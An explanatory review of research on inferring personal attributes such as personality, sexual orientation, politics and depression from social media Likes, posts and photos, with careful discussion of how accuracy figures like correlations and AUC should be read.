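# Inferring personal attributes from social media: what pictures, text and Likes reveal beyond what users disclose

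## Disclosure, inference and how accuracy is measured

Attribute inference means estimating a fact that a person has not stated about themselves from other things they posted or did. It draws on the person's digital footprint, the record of posts, photos, Likes, profile details, contacts and activity they leave on a platform. Marketers and computer forensic investigators have long made such estimates, and social media gave computer scientists and psychologists the data to make them on a large scale. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 studies, published up to the autumn of 2018, that had predicted demographic attributes automatically from digital footprints. The studies covered 14 attributes, including gender, age, income, religion and sexual orientation.

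Research on this topic addresses two questions that are easy to confuse: how much an observer can infer beyond what a user has disclosed, and how often the inference is right. A program can produce a long, intimate profile that is mostly wrong, or guess only a user's sex and nearly always be right.

### Three levels of disclosure

Ruth, an invented user, posts ten times in one spring. Her profile gives a first name and a picture of a dog. In one caption, under a photo of a cake, she mentions that she has just turned 34. Another photo shows her lunch on a desk, with a hospital lanyard at the edge of the frame. The other eight posts seem to reveal little. She complains that the 6:52 train was cancelled, photographs a coffee with a legible station sign behind it and an evening sky with a water tower from her kitchen window, and posts several runs that finish at the same bakery.

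Ruth has stated her age. She has not stated where she works, but the lanyard in one photo suggests it. No single post shows where she lives, but the station, the water tower and the bakery together might narrow it to a few streets. The train also shows when she leaves home on weekdays.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, sort exposure in the same way. Leakage is explicit when a post contains the fact itself or something very close to it, such as a visible certificate. It is implicit when the fact has to be interpreted from one post, and cross-post when it takes evidence from at least two. Their test set has 50 fictional users, whose 500 posts and 1,569 images expose 781 attributes, an average of 15.6 per user. Of these attributes, 8.0% are explicit, 28.6% implicit and 63.4% cross-post.

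Those percentages do not measure how much real users leak, because an AI model wrote the fictional profiles and planned which facts each account would expose and how. The designers based the patterns on 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle platform, but they found those accounts by searching for tags such as "boarding pass" and "payslip", and kept the ones with plenty of incidental detail. The percentages do show why a user who checks each post before publishing it can still give a good deal away.

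For single photographs, the survey *Privacy Intelligence* (2020) similarly distinguished observable information, which anyone can see in the picture, from inferential information, which takes reasoning or association. For example, a viewer might work out what event people attended from the place and their clothes.

Information at any of these levels can be false. Ruth may have borrowed the jacket with the lanyard or been at the hospital as a contractor, and even the caption could be a joke.

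### Kinds of attribute and how to check them

Researchers need the true answer from another source to score an inference, and the quality of that source varies with the kind of attribute. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which set the pattern for much of the field, shows the whole range of quality. The study used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had used the Facebook application myPersonality and shared their Likes, profiles and test results.

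Age, sex, income and location are matters of fact that records such as a birth certificate, payslip or lease could confirm, but in practice researchers mostly rely on what users type into their profiles. A guess about such a fact can also be correct at different levels of precision. Correctly guessing a person's building rather than just their city could lead a stranger to their door. Peng and colleagues therefore grade location guesses on a scale from country to address and give partial credit for coarse answers.

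Health, religion, sexual orientation and politics are harder to check. Many legal systems give this information special protection, and often only the person concerned can confirm it. Kosinski and colleagues took religion and politics from Facebook profiles, and sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field. Of their 58,466 users, 9,752 had a profile that could be classed as liberal or conservative, so the accuracy figure for politics comes from people who had already declared their views. An inference would reveal something new only about people who had not declared theirs. Applying the figure to them requires an assumption that the data cannot test. False or joking profile entries also make some of the labels wrong.

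How much an exposure matters depends on the specific value revealed as well as the category of attribute. In the rubric of Peng and colleagues, revealing that someone is a teacher is harmless, while revealing that someone is an undercover police officer belongs at the top of the scale.

Psychological traits have no document behind them at all. The usual description of personality is the Big Five, which *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) calls the most widely accepted model in academic psychology. It places each person on five scales:

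- openness to experience: intellectual and insightful, as against unimaginative
- conscientiousness: self-disciplined and organized, as against careless
- extraversion: sociable and assertive, as against reserved and shy
- agreeableness: friendly and cooperative, as against antagonistic
- neuroticism: anxious and insecure, as against confident and calm

A personality questionnaire scores each trait from the items tied to it. Agreeing with "I am reserved", for example, lowers the extraversion score. If Ruth answers 4 to that item on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the scorer reverses it to 2, averages it with her scores on the other extraversion items, and compares the result with other people's. Kosinski and colleagues used a short 20-item questionnaire to measure all five traits.

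Questionnaire scores are self-reports, which measure personality imperfectly. People tend to answer in ways that make them look good, and their answers vary from day to day. In the Kosinski study, openness scores from the same people at two points in time correlated at only 0.50. This noise limits how closely any prediction can match the scores. If half the variation in a score is noise, even a perfect measure of true openness would correlate with the questionnaire at about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. A prediction whose correlation is well below 1 may therefore be more accurate than it seems.

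### Why a post carries information about its author

Psychologists usually explain how a kitchen window or a Like can reveal character with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. A trait makes some behaviour more likely, the behaviour leaves cues, and an observer uses the cues to judge the trait. A cue is any detail that makes an attribute more or less probable, though none is conclusive.

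The model is useful because each link can be measured separately. *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?* applies it to video, defining cue validity as how strongly a cue is associated with the trait, and accuracy as the correlation between the judgement and the self-report. Cue utilization is how strongly a cue influences the observer's judgement. Observers judge accurately when they rely on valid cues, but they often rely on others. *Beware of Selfies* notes that people use cues systematically even when the cues have no predictive power. On Facebook, observers attributed more extraversion to users with more friends, up to a point, regardless of what the users were actually like.

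This is why attributed personality, the personality that observers ascribe to someone, needs its own name. Samuel Gosling and three colleagues separated it from accuracy in *A room with a cue* (2002). In two studies, observers rated strangers after seeing only their offices or bedrooms, and the researchers compared these ratings with those from the occupants and their acquaintances. Observers tended to agree with one another, and their impressions had some accuracy. Gosling explains in *Physical Environments* that part of both the agreement and the accuracy came from stereotypes about sex and race. A computer model could also rely on stereotypes, by guessing a user's sex from a photo and predicting whatever is typical of that sex. It would score above chance without having learned anything about the individual's own personality.

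Gosling's group also distinguished two ways people mark an environment, and later researchers applied the distinction to online profiles. Identity claims are deliberate signals of how someone wishes to be seen, such as Ruth's cake caption. Behavioral residue is what someone's conduct leaves behind unintentionally, such as her water tower. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* treats status updates as largely identity claims, since users can edit the words and choose what to tell.

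Curated content and residue both carry information. Although people curate their profiles, *Beware of Selfies* describes a study in which Back and colleagues found that strangers' impressions of profile owners mostly matched the owners' views of themselves. Residue is harder to control, because users rarely think of it as a message. Hinds and Joinson include in it language patterns, browsing histories and counts such as the number of posts. They also point to cues that the user did not leave. Friends tend to resemble each other in age, interests and location, so data about Ruth's contacts can fill gaps in data about Ruth.

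In this scheme, a trained model takes the observer's place. Researchers train it on a group of people for whom they have both the footprint and the right answer, and it learns which cues went with which answers in that group. It does this without a theory of why they went together, so a cue that was valid among American Facebook users in 2012 may be useless somewhere else.

### What a correlation means for one person

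For scores such as age or extraversion, studies report the correlation, r, between predicted and true values. An r of 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the truth, and 1 means they follow it exactly. A negative r means that predictions tend to be higher when the true values are lower. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so r = 0.30 corresponds to 9%, which sounds smaller but describes the same result. Neither figure is much help in judging how often a prediction about one person would be right.

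A median split makes it concrete. Ask only whether a person is above or below the middle of the population on extraversion, and whether the prediction puts them on the same side. A coin is right half the time. If scores and predictions both follow a bell curve, and do so jointly, the share on the correct side is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This follows from plotting each person as a point, with the true score on the horizontal axis and the predicted score on the vertical axis, both measured from the middle. With no correlation, the cloud of points is round and each quarter of the plot holds 25% of the people. Correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal, so more people fall in the two quarters where score and prediction agree and fewer in the other two. For r = 0.30, the arcsine is 0.305, and dividing it by π gives 0.097. Adding this to the 50% expected with no correlation puts 59.7% of people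 in the two quarters that agree. For r = 0.40, the share is 63.1%.

Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) trace the conversion to a 1994 paper by the statistician William Dunlap, who stated it for pairs of people. The converted value is also the probability that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher true score has the higher prediction. *CL*, a teaching note from East Carolina University, has a table of converted values.

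| r | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side of the median | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

Dunlap's own example was the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated at 0.40 in data Karl Pearson published in 1896. At that correlation, a man taller than average had a 63% chance of having a son taller than average. A personality prediction with r = 0.40 is about as informative about a user's extraversion as a father's height is about his son's.

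These predictions are weak for an individual. At r = 0.30, they correctly place about 10 more people in 100 above or below the median than coin-flipping would. But accuracy is higher for people with extreme predictions. At r = 0.40, a person whose prediction is two standard deviations above the average prediction is truly above the median about 81% of the time, while for a person whose prediction is near the middle the figure is close to 50%. Selecting only the few thousand users with the highest predictions out of a million can therefore give much better accuracy than the 63% across all users.

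### Why an AUC of 0.88 is not "88% correct"

For yes-or-no attributes, studies often report the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the attribute than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Height again shows how AUC differs from accuracy. By the national statistics in the East Carolina note, a randomly chosen young American man is taller than a randomly chosen young woman 92% of the time, so height predicts sex with an AUC of 0.92. With equal numbers of each sex, a rule that classifies everyone over 67 inches as a man and everyone else as a woman is right about 84% of the time. The accuracy is lower because classifying one person alone is harder than comparing two people when one is known to be a man and the other a woman.

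Kosinski and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay from heterosexual men by their Likes. They correctly define the AUC in their paper as the chance of telling two users apart when one comes from each group. The University of Cambridge's press release made a different claim, that the models were "88% accurate for determining male sexuality". Under the same bell-curve assumptions as for height, an AUC of 0.88 means the models would classify about 80% of men correctly if the two groups were equally large.

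The researchers labelled 4.3% of the men in the sample as homosexual, so a program that called every man heterosexual would be right 95.7% of the time. The model could reach about 96%, but only with a cut-off so strict that it missed about 85% of the gay men. The percentage of correct answers therefore means little unless it is compared with a baseline, the score from always guessing the larger group.

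The same confusion arose when researchers described a model that classified dating-site photographs, with an AUC of 0.91, as 91% accurate. Howard (2017), a data scientist and co-founder of fast.ai, called that wording "quite misleading". In Scientific American's *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus*, Eric Siegel calls the AUC a "pairing test" and objects that people outside a laboratory don't come in pairs with one from each category guaranteed.

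Researchers still have good reason to use the AUC, because it does not reward always guessing the most common answer. Among the Facebook users whose religion the study recorded as Christian or Muslim, 90% were Christian. Always answering "Christian" would be correct 90% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5. The model's AUC of 0.82 is lower than 90%, but the model is a much better predictor. The AUC measures how well a model ranks people. How many of the people it picks out really have the attribute also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has it.

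Studies of attribute inference vary in which of these measures they report. Hinds and Joinson recorded percent correct, AUC and several others across 327 studies, and report that predictions of gender are often at least 80% correct. The baseline for that figure is 50% where the sexes are balanced, but it would be 62% in the sample of Kosinski and colleagues, where 62% of users were women.

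## Predictions from Likes and written posts

Most of the evidence on Likes and posts comes from a single pool of volunteers. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) reports that roughly 4.5 million people installed myPersonality, the Facebook application behind the Kosinski study, between 2007 and 2012. Users could donate their status updates as well as their Likes. Five of the studies below, the latest from 2023, use data from this pool. Because they describe much the same people, who were mostly women and about 24 years old on average, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

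### From a table of Likes to a prediction

Kosinski and colleagues started with a table that had a row for each of their 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked, such as bands, films, brands and joke pages. A cell held a 1 if that user had liked that thing and a 0 if not. The users had made about 10 million Likes in total, so only about 0.3% of the cells held a 1.

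A table that sparse is hard to learn from, so the researchers compressed it with singular-value decomposition, a method that finds Likes that tend to occur together. If people who like one rapper usually like several others, a single number can record how strongly a user's Likes follow that pattern. The researchers kept the 100 strongest patterns, called components, so 100 numbers described each user instead of 55,814.

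The last step was regression. For age, the model had the form

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are the user's 100 numbers, and the fitting procedure chooses α and the βs that bring the results closest to the known ages. For yes-or-no attributes, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. Where few users had supplied the answer, as with drug use, the researchers kept only 30 components. They tested everything by ten-fold cross-validation: fit the model to nine tenths of the users, predict the remaining tenth, and repeat until every user has had a turn in the tenth left out. No prediction then comes from a model fitted to the same person's answer.

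| Attribute predicted from Likes | Result |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | AUC 0.95 |
| Sex | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | AUC 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | AUC 0.65–0.73 |
| Parents still together when the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 |
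| Age | r = 0.75 |
| Density of the friendship network | r = 0.52 |
| Number of friends | r = 0.47 |
| Openness | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | r = 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism | r = 0.29–0.30 |
| Satisfaction with life | r = 0.17 |

(The range for the three weaker personality traits combines the paper's upper limit with the lower limit in *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of the field.)

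Kosinski and colleagues conclude that a user's Likes are about as informative about openness as the test score, since predictions from Likes correlated with test scores at 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between two sittings of their questionnaire. But a perfect measure of openness could have reached a correlation of 0.71 with such noisy scores, well above 0.43. For the other four traits, the predictions' correlation with test scores was only about half the correlation between sittings.

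A typical user in the study had 68 Likes. To test how the number of Likes affected accuracy, the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and gave the models random subsets of those Likes. Predictions from even one Like were better than guessing, and each further Like improved accuracy by less than the one before.

### Predictions that rest on indirect Likes

Some predictive Likes have an obvious link to the attribute. Liking "No H8 Campaign", the page of a gay rights movement, was a good predictor that a man was gay. But even a strongly predictive Like contributes little overall if few users have it. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". For the rest, the model had to rely on popular but only moderately indicative Likes, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives".

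Several weak cues can combine into a strong prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten pages are each 1.5 times as common among gay men as among heterosexual men, and that within each group, liking one page is unrelated to liking another. A gay man is then about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as likely as a heterosexual man to like all ten. Liking all ten raises the probability that a man is gay from the sample's base rate of 4.3% to about 72%. The real gain is smaller because Likes are correlated; fans of one singer tend to like similar ones. Still, the man would not see any of these Likes as disclosing his sexual orientation.

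Since under 5% of gay users had Liked explicit pages, those pages could have contributed little to the result for men. If the share was the same among gay men, and the model ranked every gay man with an explicit Like above every heterosexual man, the AUC for the other 95% would have to be about 0.87 to produce the overall 0.88. The finding on inference beyond disclosure is therefore solid for this sample, at least as far as Likes go.

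The evidence is weaker for the people who have the most to lose from exposure because, as with politics, the study covers only users who had declared the attribute on their profiles. Kosinski and colleagues warn that avoiding explicitly gay content may not stop others from discovering a person's orientation. This seems plausible, but a man who hides his orientation may also be more careful about liking musicals such as "Wicked", which was another good predictor.

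For other attributes, the link between a Like and the trait is unclear. The best predictors of high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "Science" and "Curly Fries", and those of low intelligence included "Sephora" and "Harley Davidson", though only 1,350 users had taken the intelligence test. Kosinski and colleagues see no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence. A user who wanted to look less predictable could not guess which Likes to remove.

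### What the words in posts add

Users choose Likes from existing options but write posts in their own words. Psychologists had usually analysed such text with fixed word lists. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts common words into 64 categories, such as family, anger and occupation, and researchers count how often someone uses each.

Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, drew their vocabulary from users' posts instead of preset word lists. They analyzed 15.4 million status updates from about 75,000 myPersonality users who had each written at least 1,000 words, and extracted every word and short phrase that at least 1% of the users had used. They added 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that a program groups because they occur in the same messages, such as the days of the week. They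 then correlated each item with each trait, holding age and sex constant, and kept only correlations that passed a very strict significance test.

Many of the results are what anyone would expect. Extraverts were more likely to write "party" and "love you", introverts "computer", "Internet" and "reading", and users high in neuroticism "sick of" and "depressed". Users high in openness wrote "art", "universe" and "soul" more often, while those low in openness more often used spellings such as "2day" and "ur". The researchers were surprised that introverts mentioned anime and manga more, and that emotionally stable people wrote more about sports, church and the beach.

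To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted models to three quarters of the users and predicted the rest:

| | LIWC word lists | Words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, share correct | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Age, r | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Openness, r | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion, r | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness, r | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness, r | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism, r | 0.21 | 0.31 |

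The baseline for sex was again about 62%, the share of women among the users. Adding the LIWC categories to the open vocabulary gave no improvement.

Models predicted sex and age far more accurately than personality, partly because posts come close to stating the first two. "Homework" was characteristic of users aged 13 to 18, "semester" of those aged 19 to 22, and "my wife" of men. A model that guesses an age from "homework" barely goes beyond what the user disclosed. Personality predictions involve more inference in the strict sense, because users almost never post their personality scores.

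The method needs data from many people whose attributes are already known. When Schwartz and colleagues reran a more lenient version of their analysis of sex differences in word use on random samples, they found no significant words with 50 users, 7 with 500 and 1,489 with 5,000. So in 2013, only someone with a collection like myPersonality could have built such a model.

Park and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, replaced this model a year later. They used nearly the same data but fitted the new model to 66,732 users and tested it on another 4,824. Correlations with self-reports were 0.43 for openness, 0.42 for extraversion, 0.37 for conscientiousness and 0.35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. At the average correlation of 0.38, the model places about 62 people in 100 on the correct side of the median.

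Park and colleagues' main contribution was to test whether the predictions behave like a measure of personality. Predictions from one six-month stretch of posts correlated at 0.70 on average with predictions from the next, which is within the usual range for questionnaires. But the predictions distinguished the traits less well than self-reports did. Conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at 0.44 in the language-based predictions and only 0.17 in self-reports. They suggest this is because people low in either trait swear and complain more. A model that mostly detects swearing would score above chance on both traits but could not tell a careless person from an unfriendly one.

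### Programs against friends and spouses

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, superseded the 2013 results on predicting personality from Likes. The study used 86,220 volunteers who had answered the full 100-item questionnaire. Facebook friends also filled in a personality questionnaire about each volunteer. The model's predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' self-reports at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

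According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge news article on the study, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse, while the average user had about 227. These widely repeated numbers sound more dramatic than the correlations behind them. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a correlation of 0.56 places about 69 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, and 0.49 places about 66.

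The friends also used a poor questionnaire, with only ten items, two for each trait. Park and colleagues, whose volunteers' friends used the same short form, found that the friends' ratings agreed with self-reports at only 0.32, against 0.39 for the language model, and attributed the low figure to the form. Well-acquainted raters usually agree with self-reports at 0.40 to 0.60. With a full questionnaire, the friends might well have closed the gap.

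The comparison also favours the model because accuracy is measured against self-reports. A model trained on thousands of self-reports learns how people of a given kind answer the questionnaire, and friends get no such training. Youyou and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the model's scores also predicted facts outside the questionnaire, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, better than friends' ratings did. For some of these, the model's scores even predicted better than the person's own questionnaire scores. This evidence is weaker for politics than for health, because a score computed from Likes for political pages will track political attitudes whether or not it captures personality.

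The most useful result may be that friends' ratings and language-based predictions capture different information. When Park and colleagues averaged the two, the correlation with self-reports was 0.45, higher than for either alone. An employer or a political campaign of the kind that made Cambridge Analytica notorious usually has no friend's rating to add, so the correlation for the model alone is the relevant one in those cases.

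Correlations are hard to compare across these papers because they depend on questionnaire length and on whether they have been corrected for noise. Longer questionnaires contain less noise, which raises every correlation. The same language model reached 0.34 among users who took the 20-item version and 0.41 among those who took the 100-item one. Some teams also adjust their published correlations to correct for the remaining noise. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) lists correlations of 0.54 to 0.63 for 1,943 Facebook users, well above anything Park and colleagues obtained. Their test sample also had 1,943 people with 100-item scores, so this is probably a newer model applied to the same users. If the newer figures include a noise correction, some of the gain comes from that correction.

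### Depression in medical records

Health is a harder test because predictions can be checked against a doctor's diagnosis instead of a questionnaire. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked patients at an urban emergency department in the United States for access to their Facebook history and medical records. Of the patients who agreed, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The researchers matched each of them with five patients who had none, and used only posts written before the first diagnosis. The final sample was 683 people.

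The model for predicting depression diagnoses from Facebook posts reached an AUC of 0.69. The AUC was 0.72 with posts from only the last six months before the diagnosis, among users who had written enough, and 0.62 with posts that ended three months before it. In Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*, Eichstaedt said that, as a baseline, an algorithm that called nobody depressed would be about 85% accurate. The model performed about as well as screening questionnaires had when other researchers checked them against medical records. Both performed modestly, and medical records are an imperfect standard, since doctors often miss depression and some of the comparison patients may have had it.

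The language that predicted depression included words for sadness ("tears", "cry", "pain"), loneliness ("miss") and hostility ("hate", "ugh"), along with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". The most predictive topic was "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues note that people with depression visit emergency departments more often, which would explain this. The model may therefore have partly detected frequent contact with hospitals, which gives doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. The model forecasts when depression will enter the record, which may be long after the illness began.

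In a later study, *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, posts from 999 patients improved on predictions from demographics alone for 18 of 21 categories of disease, particularly diabetes and mental illness. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* studied people with confirmed diagnoses and identified those with schizophrenia spectrum and mood disorders from Facebook activity more than a year before their first psychiatric admission. But Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) found in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* that the language of depression differs by race. Their model was more than three times less predictive for Black users than for white users, according to Penn Today.

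*Head versus heart* (2022) compared predictions of questionnaire-measured depression from users' posts with predictions from their age and sex. Age and sex alone gave a correlation of 0.25, LIWC word lists gave 0.28, and BERT, a neural language model, gave 0.31. Combining BERT with age and sex gave 0.32. Age and sex alone therefore gave most of the accuracy available, and moving from word lists to a neural network added only 0.03.

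### Language models with no training for the task

The models described so far had to be trained on data from thousands of people whose attributes the researchers already knew. With a general-purpose language model, anyone can paste in a stranger's posts and ask it to infer that person's attributes, without first collecting training data.

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer the Big Five personality traits of 1,000 myPersonality users from their posts. They gave the models each user's latest 200 status updates in batches of 20 and asked them to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each trait, without examples of correct answers. They asked three times and averaged the ratings.

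The correlation with self-reports averaged 0.29 across both models and all five traits, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 (0.31 against 0.27), but the difference was not significant for any single trait. The models reached much of this accuracy with only twenty status updates. Peters and Matz describe the result as slightly lower than that of purpose-built models, but the gap is larger in the fairest comparison. All their users had taken the 100-item questionnaire, and Park and colleagues reached 0.41 for such users. Still, GPT-4's 0.31 with no training data was higher than the LIWC word lists had achieved with data from tens of thousands of people.

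Peters and Matz also report more accurate predictions for women and younger users on several traits, meaning that the ratings fell closer to self-reports. The correlations between ratings and self-reports, calculated within each sex and age group, did not differ significantly between groups. The models therefore ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women.

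Women in the sample rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, but both models rated women much more agreeable than men. Women also rated themselves more neurotic, but the models' ratings showed no significant difference. These mismatches could come from a stereotype in the training data, or women may write more warmly in public than they describe themselves in a questionnaire. The study can't distinguish these explanations. Friends also rated 68 of the users, and on conscientiousness the models' ratings were closer to the friends' ratings than either were to the users' own. The models' ratings of that trait may therefore be closer to how others see the users than to how the users see themselves.

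Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, provide a test outside the myPersonality pool. They gave two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even after they combined both models and several points in time, the correlations with self-reports were lower than in any earlier study here:

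| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and colleagues, Likes | 0.43 | 0.29–0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29–0.30 | 0.29–0.30 |
| Park and colleagues, trained on posts | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Peters and Matz, GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Marengo and colleagues, combined | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

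The language, the people and the questionnaire all changed, so the drop does not show that newer models are worse. The Italian users answered a noisy form with only two items per trait, but noise explains only part of the drop. In *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, which used the same form, extraversion was the most internally consistent scale, yet the correlation for extraversion among the Italian users was still only 0.27.

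The two models' ratings of extraversion correlated at 0.83, three times their correlation with the users' own answers. The lowest agreement between models was 0.58, on neuroticism. Ratings were also fairly stable over time, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between inferences two years apart. The ratings are therefore consistent, but only loosely related to how users describe themselves. On average, the models also rated the Italian users as less agreeable, less conscientious and more extraverted than the users rated themselves. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also underrated agreeableness and conscientiousness among the myPersonality users, so this may be a general tendency when models rate people from Facebook posts. Agreement between two models is poor evidence that either is right, since both may have learned the same stereotypes from similar training text.

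Researchers have since returned to training models on labelled data as well as prompting them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes work in which a language model converts posts into numbers and a simple supervised model uses them to make the prediction. It also describes fine-tuning on PANDORA, a set of about 17 million Reddit comments with personality labels. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an experiment by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4, prompted only, inferred the Big Five from written text with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, and its confidence in each rating was a poor guide to accuracy.

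## Predictions from profile pictures and posted photos

Likes and words are easy to count because thousands of users click the same page or type the same phrase. A photograph is a grid of pixels, so researchers must first decide what to measure in it. As computer vision improved, they moved from measuring colours to analysing faces, then objects, and finally to measuring features that don't correspond to anything people have a name for.

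### What a program measures in a picture

The simplest measurements concern colour. A program describes each dot by its hue (red, green, blue and so on), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its brightness, then averages these over the picture. Some studies turn the averages into a mood score. Branz, Brockmann and Hinze (2020), in *Red Is Open-Minded, Blue Is Conscientious*, used a formula from a 1994 psychology experiment:

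pleasure = 0.69 × brightness + 0.22 × saturation

A photo of a sunny car park therefore scores higher than one of a candlelit wedding. Composition measures include sharpness, the number of distinct regions, and whether the main object sits about a third of the way across the frame, as photographers often recommend.

Face detectors came next. They count the faces in a picture and measure how much of it each one fills. Commercial versions also estimate whether a person is smiling or wearing glasses and how their head is tilted.

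Neural networks could then recognise what else a picture shows. In *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality based on images*, Samani, Guntuku and colleagues (2018) used networks that estimate how likely a picture is to show each of 1,000 kinds of object and 365 kinds of scene. These lists leave out much of what people post, including faces, so the researchers added a commercial tagging service.

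The last step was to use the 4,096 numbers the network computes just before its output, instead of the output itself. These numbers summarise the picture, but nobody can say what any one of them represents. Researchers feed them into a regression, as Kosinski and colleagues did with the components derived from Likes.

In *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017), Segalin, Kosinski and colleagues compared four sets of measurements on 11,736 profile pictures from the myPersonality pool, one per user. For each trait, they tested how often a program could tell users whose questionnaire scores were in the highest quarter from those in the lowest quarter. Guessing would be right half the time.

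| Measurements | Number per picture | Correct, range over the five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, composition, texture and faces | 82 | 52–55% |
| Small visual patterns, such as edges and corners | 960 | 54% |
| Properties of the image file, such as compression settings | 280 | 53–55% |
| Learned network features | 4,096 | 59–61% |
| All four together | 5,418 | 60–62% |

The learned features gave the best predictions, and adding the other sets barely improved them. The file properties did about as well as colour and composition, although file properties partly depend on the camera and the editing software.

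These percentages leave out the middle half of users, who are the hardest to classify. When Segalin and colleagues split all users at the average, the program was right 55% of the time for four traits and 56% for extraversion. Under the conversion used earlier, that is a correlation of roughly 0.16 to 0.19. This is about half of what models achieved with Likes or posts, though the program had only one picture per person.

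The team also asked 23 people to rate 150 of the pictures, half from each extreme. On average, the raters were right 60% of the time on extraversion and 58% on neuroticism, compared with 68% and 69% for the program. But the program was right only 62% and 60% of the time on the larger test. With 150 pictures, chance can move a score by about eight points either way, so the program's true lead over people may be very small.

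Vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that take both images and text, could replace all of these steps. There seems to be no sound test yet that compares their predictions from users' own photos with those users' questionnaire scores, so the figures here come from older, purpose-built models.

### Which cues went with which trait

Single cues in pictures correlate very weakly with personality traits. Among the colour, composition and face measures that Segalin and colleagues list, the strongest correlation with any trait was 0.09, between the amount of red and extraversion. Even that figure comes from users in the highest and lowest quarters, where correlations are larger than in the whole group.

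*Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice* (Liu, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2016) covered a much larger sample of 66,502 Twitter users, but almost none of them had taken a personality test. The researchers instead estimated their traits from their tweets, using the language model that Schwartz, Park and others had trained on Facebook posts. For 254 other users who had also answered a questionnaire, such estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at only 0.15 to 0.22. The main results therefore show which profile pictures go with which style of writing, and are only indirect evidence about personality.

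Liu and colleagues also studied 434 users with real questionnaire scores. Of the 260 correlations they computed between picture cues and traits in this sample, 3 were significant at the 1% level, and chance alone would produce two or three.

Still, both studies agree on faces. Users high in conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness more often showed faces, and users high in openness less often did. The other patterns below come mainly from the tweet-based estimates:

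| Trait | Profile pictures of users high in the trait |
|---|---|
| Openness | Often no face; sharper, with more contrast; little smiling |
| Conscientiousness | One face, smiling |
| Extraversion | Several faces; warm colours; no reading glasses |
| Agreeableness | Faces, smiling; bright but often blurred |
| Neuroticism | Often no face; otherwise a large face with little expression |

A profile picture with no face had a correlation of −0.12 with estimated conscientiousness and −0.11 with extraversion. Ruth's picture of her dog would therefore slightly lower a model's estimate of both traits. Smiling correlated more strongly with being a woman (0.23) than with any personality trait, and Liu and colleagues had to remove the effects of age and sex before they calculated the correlations with personality.

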